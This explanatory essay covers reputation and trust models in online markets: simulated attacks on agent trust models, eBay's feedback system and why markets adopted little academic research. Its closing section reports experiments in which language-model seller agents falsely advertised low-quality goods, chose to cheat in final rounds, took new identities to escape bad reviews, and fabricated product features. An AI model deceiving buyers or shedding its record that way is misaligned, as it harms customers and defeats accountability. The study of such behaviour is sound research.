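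Re-entry attackers made those sellers very hard to find. The attackers never meant to deliver anything, so they could advertise all 1,000 products, and each product had 250 fake offers. Honest sellers offered at most ten products each, so each product had only one or two honest offers on average. A buyer choosing among strangers would almost always pick a fake offer. The buyer's complaint would then warn others about an account that the attacker was about to abandon.

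TRAVOS did worse than Beta against every deliberate attack. Kerr and Cohen think this was because of its precautions against lying witnesses. Every witness in this market was honest, so doubting them only delayed useful warnings, whereas buyers using the tested version of Beta believed every report in full. A TRAVOS buyer also stops asking witnesses once it is confident, so if a seller had treated it well in ten small purchases, it wouldn't hear that the seller was now cheating others on large ones.

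### Was the test fair?

Two-thirds of the sellers in this market were dishonest, far more than most markets would survive. Kerr and Cohen justified this by arguing that a defence against cheats should still work when there are many of them, which is reasonable. They also argued that if cheating pays, more sellers will cheat. That assumes cheating would also pay in a mostly honest market, where there would be fewer fake offers and buyers would find good sellers sooner. They left other mixtures of sellers to future work.

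The attackers could also open unlimited accounts for free. Kerr and Cohen considered this realistic because a large market cannot feasibly check every trader's identity. But the re-entry and proliferation attacks both depend on free accounts, so the results would probably be quite different if each account cost money.

Kerr and Cohen also did not try to optimise the attackers' settings, such as the 45 honest days. This makes their results stronger, because a real cheat could look for better settings. Hazard and Singh ran a similar search, in which a self-interested agent looked for the most profitable sequence of good and bad behaviour. Against the Beta model, the best strategy was to build a reputation for a while, exploit it, and start again.

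### Four good deals for every bad one

In *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, Salehi-Abari and White studied a con man, a seller that cheats once, behaves well until its trust score recovers, and then cheats again. They proved that it can repeat this indefinitely, without changing its name, against ReGreT, FIRE, an early version of Yu and Singh's model, and models that use the Beta formula, including TRAVOS.

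For this last group the proof is short. To keep its score at *T*, the seller needs

*T* / (1 − *T*)

good deals for each bad one. That is 4 good deals for a score of 0.8, 9 for a score of 0.9 and 19 for a score of 0.95. The number never rises, however often the seller has cheated before. The seller also doesn't need to know how the buyer has set up its model. The same is true of ReGreT, while against FIRE and Yu and Singh's model the con man has to know the settings to work out how many good deals it needs.

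Whether this defeats the model is debatable. A seller who delivers four times out of five is 80% reliable, so a score of 0.8 is correct. The harm comes from the seller choosing which buyer to cheat. It can deliver four $10 orders and then take the money for a $500 order without delivering, and the fifth buyer can't tell from the score that a larger order is more likely to be the one that fails.

In Salehi-Abari and White's own scheme, AER, the buyer's agent increases the penalty for cheating and reduces the credit for good behaviour every time a seller cheats. With one of the settings they tried, the seller needs 4 good deals to recover from its first offence, 8 from its second, 15 from its third and 30 from its fourth. They proved that the number keeps growing, so no fixed cycle of good deals and cheating works for long.

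AER has drawbacks, however. An honest grower whose lorry has broken down four times over the years would need the same 30 good deals as a con man. A con man can also escape the growing penalty by opening a new account.

### When the witnesses lie

Kerr and Cohen made every buyer honest to give the models their best chance. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Robustness of Trust Models and Combinations for Handling Unfair Ratings*, studied buyers who lie to help a dishonest seller. They argued that this problem is more urgent because the law can deal with a seller who doesn't deliver, while a false rating is merely unethical. Their argument is less convincing when the seller is an anonymous account that has already closed.

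Their market had 20 buyers and 20 sellers. Two large sellers, one honest and one dishonest, shared half of the trade. Either 6 or 14 of the buyers were liars, who used one of three methods:

- constant: always lie
- camouflage: give honest ratings at first, then lie
- whitewashing: lie once, then come back under a new name

Zhang and colleagues tested four models. One was the 2004 extension of Beta, which filters out ratings that disagree with the majority. iCLUB also filters ratings, but it compares witnesses with the buyer's own experience when there is enough of it and otherwise uses the majority. TRAVOS and a model called Personalized keep all the ratings and discount the less credible ones.

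In the table, 1 means honest buyers always chose the honest large seller over the dishonest one, and −1 means they always chose the dishonest one. The last two rows are combinations.

| Model | 6 liars: constant | Camouflage | Whitewashing | 14 liars: constant | Camouflage | Whitewashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta with filter | 0.84 | 0.87 | −0.48 | −0.98 | −0.63 | −0.60 |
| iCLUB | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.95 | −0.16 |
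| TRAVOS | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| Personalized | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.67 | −1.00 |
| TRAVOS, then Beta | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.91 | −0.57 | 0.98 |
| Personalized, then Beta | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

(Scores can slightly exceed 1 because the number of purchases from the large sellers was random.)

No single model resisted every attack. Filtering by majority failed when most buyers were liars, as TRAVOS's designers had warned. Discounting ratings by credibility fails when the liars' ratings still carry too much weight. Suppose 14 liars each have a credibility of 0.4, 6 honest buyers each have 0.6, and everybody has rated a dishonest seller once. The liars' praise adds up to 5.6 and the honest complaints to 3.6, so the seller scores 0.59. An honest seller, praised by the honest buyers and criticized by the liars, scores 0.41.

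The combination that worked best discounts first and filters second:

1. Use TRAVOS or Personalized to estimate each witness's credibility.
2. Discard every witness below 0.5.
3. Pass the remaining ratings to Beta or iCLUB, which filters them again and calculates the score.

In the example, step 2 removes all 14 liars. The 6 honest ratings then give the dishonest seller a score of 0.13 and the honest one 0.88. The reverse order did not help when Beta was the filter, because Beta removed honest buyers before the discounting began.

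The method relies on liars falling just below the cut-off. TRAVOS followed by Beta failed against 14 camouflaged liars, because their early honest ratings had lifted most of them slightly above 0.5. Combinations with iCLUB as the filter scored at least 0.91 against every attack. But the test market had 20 buyers who traded every day for 100 days, so each could learn far more about the others than buyers on a large site can. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test lying buyers together with Kerr and Cohen's cheating sellers, although a real fraudster could use both.

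### Tests the designers wrote themselves

Irissappane, Jiang and Zhang complained that designers had evaluated most reputation systems only in their own frameworks, using simple simulations and very few competing systems. Jelenc, Hermoso and colleagues observed in *Decision making matters* (2013) that the designers' own proposal often came out best. They found this unsurprising because designers build such tests to show off a new model's features. A complete test would also include situations that break the model's assumptions.

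The critics' own work partly fits this pattern. Salehi-Abari and White's model, AER, resisted the con man they had modelled. Hazard and Singh rated highest an approach they had helped develop, in which agents estimate how patient a seller is. Kerr and Cohen are an exception, because their Basic Trunits model failed against every deliberate attack except value imbalance.

Even a neutral test can give misleading results, because a trust model usually doesn't specify what a buyer should do with its scores, and whoever runs the test has to add a rule. Buyers who always choose the seller with the highest score may never find out that another seller is better, while those who sometimes try others learn more but get cheated more often. Two models tested with the same rule can also lead buyers to different sellers, which leaves the models with different evidence. Jelenc and colleagues tested five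 well-known models with two rules and found that the choice of rule affected how well the models did. They recommended giving every model the same evidence and checking the accuracy of its scores directly.

This also matters for Kerr and Cohen's results. Some of the models they tested had no rule for choosing a seller, so Kerr and Cohen assumed that buyers would pick the one with the highest score. Their buyers apparently bought even when every seller was a stranger. More cautious buyers could have refused, and sellers would have earned less by re-entering, but honest newcomers would also have lost sales.

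Despite these problems, the attacks are better evidence than the original demonstrations. One successful attack refutes a claim that a model is safe under the conditions tested, but a model that survives a list of known attacks may still be vulnerable to an unknown one. In *Identifying Vulnerabilities in Trust and Reputation Systems*, Güneş, Tran-Thanh and Norman therefore used a program to search for attacks instead of choosing them by hand, and applied it to Beta, TRAVOS, EigenTrust and a later model called HABIT.

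In one example, a seller ranked third out of five controls three witnesses and can add five false ratings. It uses one to praise itself, one against the second-place seller, and three against the leader. The attacker's own score rises only from 0.62 to 0.63, but the leader's falls from 0.72 to 0.62, and the attacker moves into first place.

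## Why did online markets adopt so little of the trust research?

While researchers were testing trust models in simulated markets, eBay ran a real market with a score that anyone could work out by hand. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) reports that 84 million people bought or sold $60 billion of goods there in 2007. There is no sign that eBay or any other large market ever scored its sellers with TRAVOS, ReGreT or FIRE.

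### eBay's score

eBay introduced its feedback system in 1996. After a sale, the buyer and seller could each rate the other +1, 0 or −1 and add a one-line comment. A user's score was the number of different people who had left a positive rating, minus the number who had left a negative one.

In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) studied 36,233 sales of items listed on one day in February 1999. Buyers rated the seller in about 52% of them, surprisingly often given that a rating takes some effort and mostly helps other people. Of these ratings, 99.1% were positive, 0.3% neutral and 0.6% negative. The 111 negative ratings included 38 from buyers who had paid and received nothing.

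Resnick and Zeckhauser doubted that 99% of buyers were happy. They suspected a "High Courtesy Equilibrium", in which people praise each other after a good sale and keep quiet after a bad one. eBay encouraged the silence by asking buyers to contact the seller before complaining. It also gave buyers no way to search a seller's record for negative comments, so they had to scroll through the praise to find them.

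The score itself also hid useful information. From the same sales, Resnick and Zeckhauser estimated the probability *P* that a buyer would leave a neutral or negative rating. For a seller with *g* good ratings and *b* neutral or negative ones, they got

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = −3.94 + 0.77 ln(*b* + 1) − 0.51 ln(*g* + 1).

| Seller's record | eBay's score | Estimated chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|
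| No ratings | 0 | 1.91% |
| 100 positive, 3 negative | 97 | 0.53% |
| 100 positive | 100 | 0.18% |

The seller with three complaints was about three times as risky as the one with none, but their scores were nearly the same.

eBay knew little about who its users were. In 1999 it checked only that a buyer's email address worked, so anyone with a bad record could register again with a new address. It later asked people with free email addresses for a credit card number, which let it notice when the same card came back.

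### The cost of free names

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out what a community loses when anyone can take a new name for free. In their model, traders meet in random pairs each round, and each can be honest or cheat. If both are honest, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Traders can see the record attached to every name but can't tell a real newcomer from a cheat with a new name.

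When names are permanent, traders can punish a cheat in the next round and treat everybody else honestly, including newcomers. But if new names are free, a cheat can avoid punishment by returning as a newcomer, so cheating is profitable unless traders treat newcomers worse than those with a good record. Friedman and Resnick call this worse treatment "paying your dues". In their version, veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, who deal honestly with veterans.

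How often they must do so depends on turnover. Suppose a tenth of the traders leave each round and the same number of new ones arrive.

1. A veteran who cheats an honest trader gains 1 more than by being honest.
2. The veteran then takes a new name and has a 90% chance of still being in the market in the next round.
3. In that round, there is a 90% chance of meeting a veteran, who cheats newcomers with probability *q*. Being cheated costs 2, the difference between gaining 1 and losing 1.
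4. There is a 10% chance of meeting another newcomer. A veteran could have cheated that newcomer with probability *q* and gained an extra 1, but someone with a new name gives up this opportunity.
5. Cheating stops paying when 0.9 × *q* × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) is at least 1, so *q* must be about 0.58 or more.

Whenever a veteran cheats a newcomer, the two together gain 1 instead of 2. If a share *α* of traders leaves each round, the community loses *α* / (2 − *α*) of what it would gain if everyone were honest. When about 10% leave each round, the loss is about 5%.

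Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large market with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better than distrusting every newcomer. It would be fairer to distrust newcomers only when somebody had cheated in the previous round, but in a large market somebody nearly always has, if only by mistake, so newcomers would still face distrust in almost every round.

Newcomers to eBay faced disadvantages that were milder than being cheated outright. New sellers had to accept lower prices, and new buyers might have to wait for a cheque to clear before the seller shipped.

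A better trust model can't remove this loss, because it can only change how badly buyers treat newcomers. Friedman and Resnick considered two ways to make names harder to replace. One was an entry fee, which wastes nothing because the money only changes hands, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat also keeps out honest traders who are poor. The other was for a trusted body to issue each person one permanent pseudonym per market, using encryption so that even it could not connect the pseudonym to the person. This restores full cooperation in the model, but somebody has to check that nobody applies twice. Large markets mostly chose a less private method and collected card numbers, bank details and identity documents.

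### What a good record was worth

If buyers ignored the scores, sellers would have little reason to protect them. Many early studies compared the prices that sellers with different records got on eBay, but an experienced seller may also take better photographs and answer questions faster. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, ran an experiment to isolate the effect of the score. One of them, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a score above 2,000. He prepared 200 pairs of similar lots, and a random device determined which lot in each pair he sold under his established name and which under one of seven new names.

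The team dropped two pairs because of a listing error. Among the rest, 63% of the lots listed under the established name sold, compared with 56% of those listed under the new names. Buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more when the seller used the established name, though that estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to almost 19%. The average starting price was only about $13, so buyers were not risking much.

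The researchers then gave three of the new names one or two negative ratings for items that were not as described, and sold another 35 matched pairs. The complaints had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. But in the 1999 data, complaints did predict later problems. Among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.71% of sales led to a neutral or negative rating if the seller had a clean record, and 2.5% if the seller had one earlier complaint. The 2.5% comes from only 7 bad sales out of 280, and 35 pairs is a small test, but buyers may well have overlooked a useful warning on the page.

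Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found a stronger effect. A seller's weekly sales grew by 5% on average before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% after it. Later negative ratings did less damage and came about 25% sooner than the first.

They also found that sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before leaving eBay. Some may have been using a good reputation to cheat buyers, as the attackers did in Kerr and Cohen's simulations. Others may have had failing businesses that shipped late before closing. Either way, a seller's good record is least reliable for their last few sales.

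### Buyers who were afraid to complain

Because sellers could rate buyers too, a buyer who complained risked getting a negative rating in return. Bolton and colleagues looked for signs of this in 700,000 eBay sales from 2006 and 2007. About 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left ratings. Both left ratings in 64% of sales, compared with the 49% expected if they had decided independently.

The timing of the ratings suggested retaliation. When both sides were dissatisfied, the seller rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who answered a negative rating with a negative one typically did so within a day, while sellers who had received a positive rating took about three days to respond. The two sides' ratings also agreed much more closely when the seller rated second (a correlation of 0.88) than when the buyer did (0.35). Sellers had a practical reason to retaliate, because eBay would remove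 ratings if both sides agreed to withdraw them, so a seller could offer to withdraw a negative rating if the buyer did the same.

Bolton and colleagues advised eBay on how to fix this, and compared two designs. In the first, blind feedback, neither side can see the other's rating in time to respond to it. This prevents retaliation, but it also removes the exchange of compliments that prompts many satisfied people to leave a rating. The second design kept the old ratings and added detailed ones that only buyers could give. After laboratory tests, eBay introduced the second design in spring 2007. Airbnb adopted a version of blind feedback in 2014.

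In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. *Rolling out trust management to cloud-based service ecosystems* (Ruohomaa and Kutvonen, 2013) reports that this annoyed some sellers so much that they started a competing reputation system. But *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) found that buyers' detailed ratings of the same sellers improved after the change. Sellers did not leave eBay any faster, so the ratings probably improved because sellers treated their customers better.

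### Refunds instead of predictions

Even accurate ratings can't help the first person a seller cheats. Markets therefore added ways for buyers to get their money back. One was escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive. Resnick and colleagues noted that eBay's users rarely used it, but Taobao, eBay's Chinese rival, made escrow a normal way to pay through its payment service, Alipay. Credit card companies already let customers dispute a charge, and Amazon and PayPal offered their own guarantees. In 2010 eBay began refunding buyers whose item never came or did not match its description.

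A guarantee greatly reduces what a buyer needs to know about a seller. Without one, a buyer should refuse to pay $450 in advance for plums worth $500 if the seller has only an 83% chance of delivering. With a full refund, the buyer gains $50 if the plums arrive and loses only time if they don't. The buyer could then reasonably deal with a much less reliable seller too.

*Reputation and Regulations* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2016) compared eBay sales before and after the 2010 guarantee. The guarantee reduced the extra amount buyers paid to sellers with eBay's "top rated" badge. It also improved sellers' behaviour and drove out bad sellers faster, presumably because sellers had to reimburse eBay for refunds. Total welfare, the combined gains of everyone in the market, rose by an estimated 2.9%.

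Guarantees shift the problem of trust from the buyer to the platform. If a seller vanishes with the money, the platform pays, so it needs to estimate how likely the seller is to deliver. But it can use information that no buyer's agent has, such as payment details and complaints from every customer, and it can delay payment to a seller it doubts.

### Were the models too easy to exploit?

Several explanations are possible. *DART*, by Salehi-Abari and White, suggests that markets had not widely adopted complicated trust models because sellers could exploit them. Simulated attacks had shown that such exploitation was possible.

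The academic models' vulnerability to attack is a weak explanation for why markets didn't adopt them. eBay introduced its score six years before the Beta system appeared and thirteen years before Kerr and Cohen published their attacks, so those attacks cannot have influenced the original choice. eBay's score was also easy to exploit. A seller with 1,000 positive ratings could cheat ten people and still have a score of 990. Ruohomaa and Kutvonen describe criminals who used a highly rated seller's account to set up a fake car auction and rob the buyer who arrived with cash. eBay kept its score despite such problems and added other protections. No public record shows a market considering one of the academic models and rejecting it as unsafe, so this explanation remains conjecture.

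### Did the platforms make the models unnecessary?

A much better supported explanation is that a central platform removed most of the problem the models were meant to solve. Yu and Singh's agents had to find witnesses through chains of referrals, whereas eBay put every rating on one page. TRAVOS had to estimate whether a witness had really dealt with a seller, which eBay already knew. From February 2000, eBay let only the seller and the winning bidder rate each other. People could still leave false ratings, but they had to stage a sale first.

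Many of the models also needed a history of repeated dealings, which eBay's users rarely had with one another. Resnick and Zeckhauser followed 1,000 sellers for five months and found that 89% of buyer-seller pairs traded only once. Most repeat purchases came within a few days, often because the buyer wanted to combine shipping. An agent using TRAVOS would rarely have had any history with either the seller or the witnesses.

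Researchers often chose to study markets without a central agency. Salehi-Abari and White considered only decentralised models because they thought a central agency was expensive to run and would bring down the whole system if it failed. Those are real disadvantages, but the markets that attracted buyers had a central agency anyway, partly because it could give refunds.

However, this cannot explain why markets ignored the Beta system, which Jøsang and Ismail had designed for a central operator to run. eBay subtracted negative ratings from positive ones, and could quickly have switched to their formula.

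### Would a better formula have helped?

Perhaps the ratings were too few and too positive for any formula to help much. The Beta formula would have given an eBay seller with 100 positive ratings a score of 0.99, and a seller with the same 100 plus three complaints 0.96, a difference buyers could easily have missed. Buyers probably never wrote most of the complaints that would have set bad sellers apart.

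Resnick and Zeckhauser's results count against the stronger version of this argument. A buyer who used their equation to skip about half of the items could have avoided 81.5% of the sales that led to a neutral or negative rating, and skipping a quarter would have avoided 57%. Their equation used only the ratings eBay already had and was simpler than most of the trust models. It could only predict the problems that buyers reported, though, and nobody knows how well it would have predicted the others.

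eBay could also learn something from silence. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, found that half of eBay's sellers had 100% positive ratings. They suggested dividing the positive ratings by all sales instead of by all ratings. Take two sellers who each have 99 positive ratings and 1 negative, one from 120 sales and the other from 150. Both have a rating of 99%, but on the new measure the first gets 82.5% and the second 66%, because more of the second seller's customers said nothing. In an experiment, eBay ranked sellers with a high value on this measure further up in some buyers' search results, and those buyers were more likely to come back and buy again.

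Poor data was a serious problem, but better formulas were still useful. The academic models concentrated on elaborate defences against witnesses who lied, and most had no way to interpret a witness who stayed silent out of politeness or fear. eBay addressed this silence directly by redesigning how it collected ratings.

### Scores for people and models for agents

eBay's users could see exactly where a score of 97 came from, which they could not have done with a probability from TRAVOS. There is some evidence that presentation mattered. In 2003 eBay began to show the percentage of positive ratings next to the score. Resnick and colleagues cite an early version of Cabral and Hortaçsu's study, which found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after this change. The ratings had been available before, but few buyers may have done the division.

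Resnick and Zeckhauser also argued that a reputation system can work even if its statistics are poor, as long as people believe in it. If dishonest sellers expect to be caught, they will stay away. A familiar score might deter them better than an accurate one.

But a market can use a complex formula and still show buyers a simple score. Since 2015, Amazon has calculated its products' star ratings with a machine-learning model instead of a plain average, and shoppers still see only the stars. A market could have hidden the Beta formula in the same way. Nobody seems to have tested whether eBay's buyers would have trusted such a score less, so it is plausible but unproven that they needed a simple formula.

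The shortage of software agents is a more convincing reason. As long as people did the shopping, there was little demand for a program that collected ratings from other programs. A person can read that one parcel was "a bit dented" and that another never arrived, and judge the complaints differently. The trust models had to reduce such experiences to numbers because the agents could not read. This explanation is hard to separate from the one about platforms, though, because the same markets had both a central operator and human buyers.

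### A standard that nobody finished

For agents to carry reputations from one market to another, the markets would have needed a common format. OASIS, an industry body that publishes open standards, set up a committee on Open Reputation Management Systems (ORMS) to write one. OASIS (2008) announced the committee that April with the support of IBM, Google, Sun, AOL, VeriSign and others. Its members had access to the research, since a reading list sent to the committee two months later, *a few more references (old and new)*, includes the eBay postcard experiment and Mui's doctoral thesis on trust models for agents.

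Ruohomaa and Kutvonen describe the committee's 2009 draft, which had fields for a score, the mean, the standard deviation, the number of ratings, and the identities of the two parties. The committee had decided not to cover the formulas for calculating scores, and it left each system to define what a score such as 4.5 meant. A market could therefore have followed the format perfectly and still sent scores that were unusable in any other market. The same lack of a shared definition had made the reputation values in the ART competition nearly worthless.

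The committee made little further progress. A draft of its data format was only at version 0.1 in September 2010. Chet Ensign, the director of standards development, wrote to the remaining members that the committee had been inactive since 2011 and had no chair. OASIS closed it on 21 April 2016.

The committee's failure seems to have resulted from the markets' choices rather than caused them, since eBay had already run its own feedback system for twelve years when the committee first met. Established markets also had little to gain from a common format for ratings. Bolton and colleagues call a market's feedback database a core asset because it keeps users loyal, and a seller who can take 2,000 positive ratings to a competitor is freer to leave. Amazon once let sellers import their eBay ratings, but stopped after eBay objected that it owned them.

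### Where similar ideas did catch on

Peer-to-peer networks provide the best test of the explanation about platforms because they had no central operator. Kevin Walsh and Emin Gün Sirer (2006), in *Experience with an Object Reputation System for Peer-to-Peer Filesharing*, describe Credence, a program that helped Gnutella users avoid fake files. Users voted on whether a file was what its name claimed. Credence gave more weight to votes from people who had voted like the user in the past, and it could extend this trust through chains of people. It worked much like the academic models, and people downloaded it more than 10,000 times.

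BitTorrent, which became far more popular, worked with much less. Each user's program uploads mainly to the users who are currently uploading to it, so it needs no witnesses. It can also check every piece of a file against a known digital fingerprint, so it detects a fake piece at once. Peers therefore needed the models only when they had no central platform and could not check quality for themselves.

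Reputation became important in filtering email, where strangers can send messages to anyone at almost no cost. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service*, by Bradley Taylor of Google (2006), describes how Gmail scored the domains that sent email. Gmail first checked that a message really came from the domain it named, since a spammer could otherwise use another domain's good record. The score was a simple proportion based on how much of the domain's mail Gmail's filters and users had classified as spam, much like the Beta system without its two added outcomes. However, Google held all the data, and ordinary users never saw the score.

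Web search has a direct link to the agent research. Hector Garcia-Molina, one of EigenTrust's three designers, also worked on TrustRank, a 2004 method for finding spam pages. TrustRank starts with a small set of sites that people have checked and passes trust along the links from them, as EigenTrust passes trust from its pre-trusted peers to others. Garcia-Molina and two colleagues tested it on data from the search engine AltaVista. Search companies keep their ranking formulas secret, so it is unclear how much they use this method.

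The review site Epinions came closest to letting each user have a personal view of whom to trust. Ruohomaa and Kutvonen explain that its users could make public lists of the reviewers they found reliable. Researchers later used these lists as data for new trust models, so in this case some of the influence ran from the website to the research.

Fraud detection is the hardest case to judge. Payment companies estimate the probability that a transaction will go wrong, which is almost exactly what Jøsang called reliability trust. But they publish little about their methods, and they could have taken the idea from credit scoring, which is decades older than software agents. The clearest case of research changing a large market is the redesign of eBay's ratings, and that came from economists who studied why people were afraid to complain.

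## Does reputation keep language-model agents honest?

An eBay score belonged to an account, and the same person or firm usually ran that account from year to year. A language-model agent can also have an account with a score, but its operator can switch to a cheaper model, rewrite the instructions or add a tool overnight, and the score stays the same. The model can also change without the operator choosing it, as when Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash. After any of these changes, a record earned with the old version may be poor evidence of how the new one will behave.

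Copying creates the opposite problem. If an operator runs 1,000 copies of one agent under 1,000 names, a complaint about one copy is evidence about all of them, but it lowers only that copy's score. The operator can then retire that copy and start another for almost nothing.

A reputation score can protect buyers by steering them away from bad sellers and by giving sellers a reason to behave well. Programmers decided how a hand-written agent would respond to a falling score, but researchers have to run experiments to find out how a language model will respond.

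### A market with hidden quality

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin, in which ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A seller could make a high-quality product for $4 or a low-quality one for $2, and could advertise either as high quality. The market fixed the price at $8 for anything advertised as high quality and $3 for anything advertised as low quality. Buyers saw the claim, the price and the seller's past ratings, and learned the true quality only after paying.

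In one condition, ratings were the only protection. In the other, a seller could also back a claim with a deposit, which was $8 for a claim of high quality. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and receive the deposit if the claim was false. The seller's profit on each unit was

price for the advertised quality − cost of the true quality − any forfeited deposit.

- An honest high-quality sale earns $8 − $4 = $4.
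- An honest low-quality sale earns $3 − $2 = $1.
- A low-quality product sold as high quality earns $8 − $2 = $6.
- The same false claim, with a deposit and a successful challenge, loses $2.

If the seller posts a deposit and buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims, the seller earns less by cheating than by selling high quality honestly. A cheated buyer has good reason to challenge, since they can recover $8 by paying a $1 fee.

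The table gives averages per run, over five runs of each condition.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 357 | 462 |
| Low quality sold as high | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Genuine high quality sold | 216 | 365 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

With deposits, false claims fell from about 13% of sales to 3%, and both sides gained. The reported profit of $1,625.40 equals 364.6 × $4 + 83 × $1 + 14 × $6, which assumes that no seller ever forfeited a deposit, even though some sellers still cheated. Perhaps they made their false claims without a deposit, which the rules allowed, in which case the deposits worked mainly as a deterrent.

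The experiment is weaker evidence about ratings than it appears to be. Buyers had so much money that they bought every unit on sale, so a bad rating never reduced a seller's sales. A perfectly calculating seller would have cheated every time. GPT-4o cheated far less, either because its training made it fairly honest or because it was told that better ratings might attract more buyers. The rate of false claims also varied a lot between runs, and in a separate set of ratings-only runs it was about 26% of listed units.

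During those runs, Lei and colleagues also gave the sellers hypothetical choices. The sellers always chose to cheat in a final round after which the market would delete their reputation. When told that past fraud had earned them many bad reviews, they chose to take a new identity in 63% of cases. Lei and colleagues described the temptation unusually plainly in these questions, but the sellers also re-entered the real market about 11 times per run, or roughly once per seller.

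The researchers then tested deposits under financial pressure by posting bad news where sellers could read it. Deposits nearly eliminated cheating after news of higher platform fees or an urgent debt. They made little difference after news of a price war, when sellers made 8.0 false sales per run with deposits and 9.8 without. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates may not hold for current models.

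### A penalty based on complaints

In TruthMarketTwin, buyers always learned the truth. A real marketplace usually has only complaints as evidence, and some of those are mistaken. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty for this situation in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* and tested it on agents that wrote listings for products from real catalogues. Each agent saw only some of a product's true features, and the researchers counted any invented feature as a fabrication.

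Instructing the agents to be honest did little. The four models tested still fabricated 63% to 80% of the features they added when competing for sales. Of the six wordings tried, only a warning that described the loss of reputation helped much, and only with two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Other models acting as buyers chose a listing with one invented feature over the honest version at least 80% of the time.

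Under the researchers' rule, a seller's reputation *r*, between 0 and 1, falls in each round by

*c* × (1 + 3.6*r*) × (complaint rate − 0.075),

and doesn't fall at all if the complaint rate is below 7.5%. The number *c* sets the overall severity. Suppose *c* is 0.5 and 27.5% of buyers complain. A seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.5 × 4.6 × 0.2 = 0.46, while a seller at 0.5 loses 0.28. The penalty is harsher for well-rated sellers because the researchers assumed that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so each complaint about one probably stands for more misled buyers.

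The 7.5% allowance protected honest sellers from mistaken complaints. Honest sellers kept all their sales with the allowance, 89% without it, and 96% under the Beta Reputation System. A careful seller could calculate how much to fabricate while staying below 7.5%, but Yang and colleagues estimate that this would do little harm unless real complaints became almost as rare as mistaken ones.

The penalty alone barely changed what the agents wrote, and they kept fabricating as their scores and sales fell. A short note added to an agent's prompt after its score dropped did reduce fabrication. The note told the agent to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have hurt them, but did not mention honesty. With the note kept in memory, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points on the two worst models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and by 17 and 34 points on the other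 two. A generic note at the same moments had no effect. Without memory, the agents went back to fabricating whenever their reputation recovered.

Explaining in every round how fabrication, reputation and sales are linked was much less effective. The agents often wrote that they should correct themselves, but they still invented about half of the features they added.

This is a serious limitation for an open market, because a seller's operator controls the agent's prompt. A marketplace could include the note in its message about the new rating, but a dishonest operator could filter it out. Newer models may connect a fall in sales with their own false claims without help. Either way, the penalty still protects some buyers, because fewer people buy from a seller with a low score.

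### When does cheating pay?

Even an agent that responds perfectly to incentives may not be honest. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model a seller that can give up its record at any time. A good record brings in business, and the seller earns a fee on it. The seller can instead take much of the money that customers have entrusted to it, lose any stake, pay the cost of starting again, and return under a new name. Leaving out the cost of providing good service and of tying up the stake, cheating pays when

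(*θ* − *s* − *f*) × *v* > *R* + *β* × (*V*ₒ − *V*ₙ).

*v* is the business the seller handles in a week. For each dollar of that business, the seller can steal *θ* but forfeits *s* in stake if it does, or it can earn *f* honestly. *R* is the cost of starting again. *V*ₒ is the future value of the seller's old record, and *V*ₙ is that of a new one. *β* is what a dollar next week is worth today.

Take a seller with an excellent record that handles $1,000 a week. It earns 6% in fees, could steal 70%, and would pay $50 to start again. There is no stake. Under a new name it would handle only $10 a week. If *β* is 0.9, for instance because there is a 10% chance each week that its operator will shut it down, then:

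1. Staying honest is worth $60 a week, or $60 / (1 − 0.9) = $600 in total.
2. Cheating brings in $700, minus the $50 for a new identity.
3. The new identity's fees are worth another $5 or so, which makes about $655.

The seller therefore cheats. The table repeats the calculation for weaker records and for a more patient seller.

| Weekly business | Honest, *β* = 0.9 | Cheating, *β* = 0.9 | Honest, *β* = 0.95 | Cheating, *β* = 0.95 |
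|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $150 | $130 | $300 | $136 |
| $500 | $300 | $305 | $600 | $311 |
| $1,000 | $600 | $655 | $1,200 | $661 |

When *β* is 0.9, the seller with the weakest record stays honest and the one with the best record cheats. A better record brings in more business, and each extra dollar of business adds 70 cents to what the seller can steal but only 60 cents to the value of its future fees. When *β* is 0.95, the same dollar adds $1.20 to the value of future fees, so a better record makes honesty more attractive. In this simplified version, the temptation to cheat rises with reputation whenever *θ* is greater than *f* / (1 − *β*).

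A stake can make honesty more profitable than cheating. Suppose the $1,000 seller must deposit $100, and tying up that money costs it $3 a week. Honesty is then worth $570 to the seller and cheating about $555. But Gatta and colleagues show that an honest seller puts less effort into its service when it has to post a larger stake, because the stake makes extra business less profitable.

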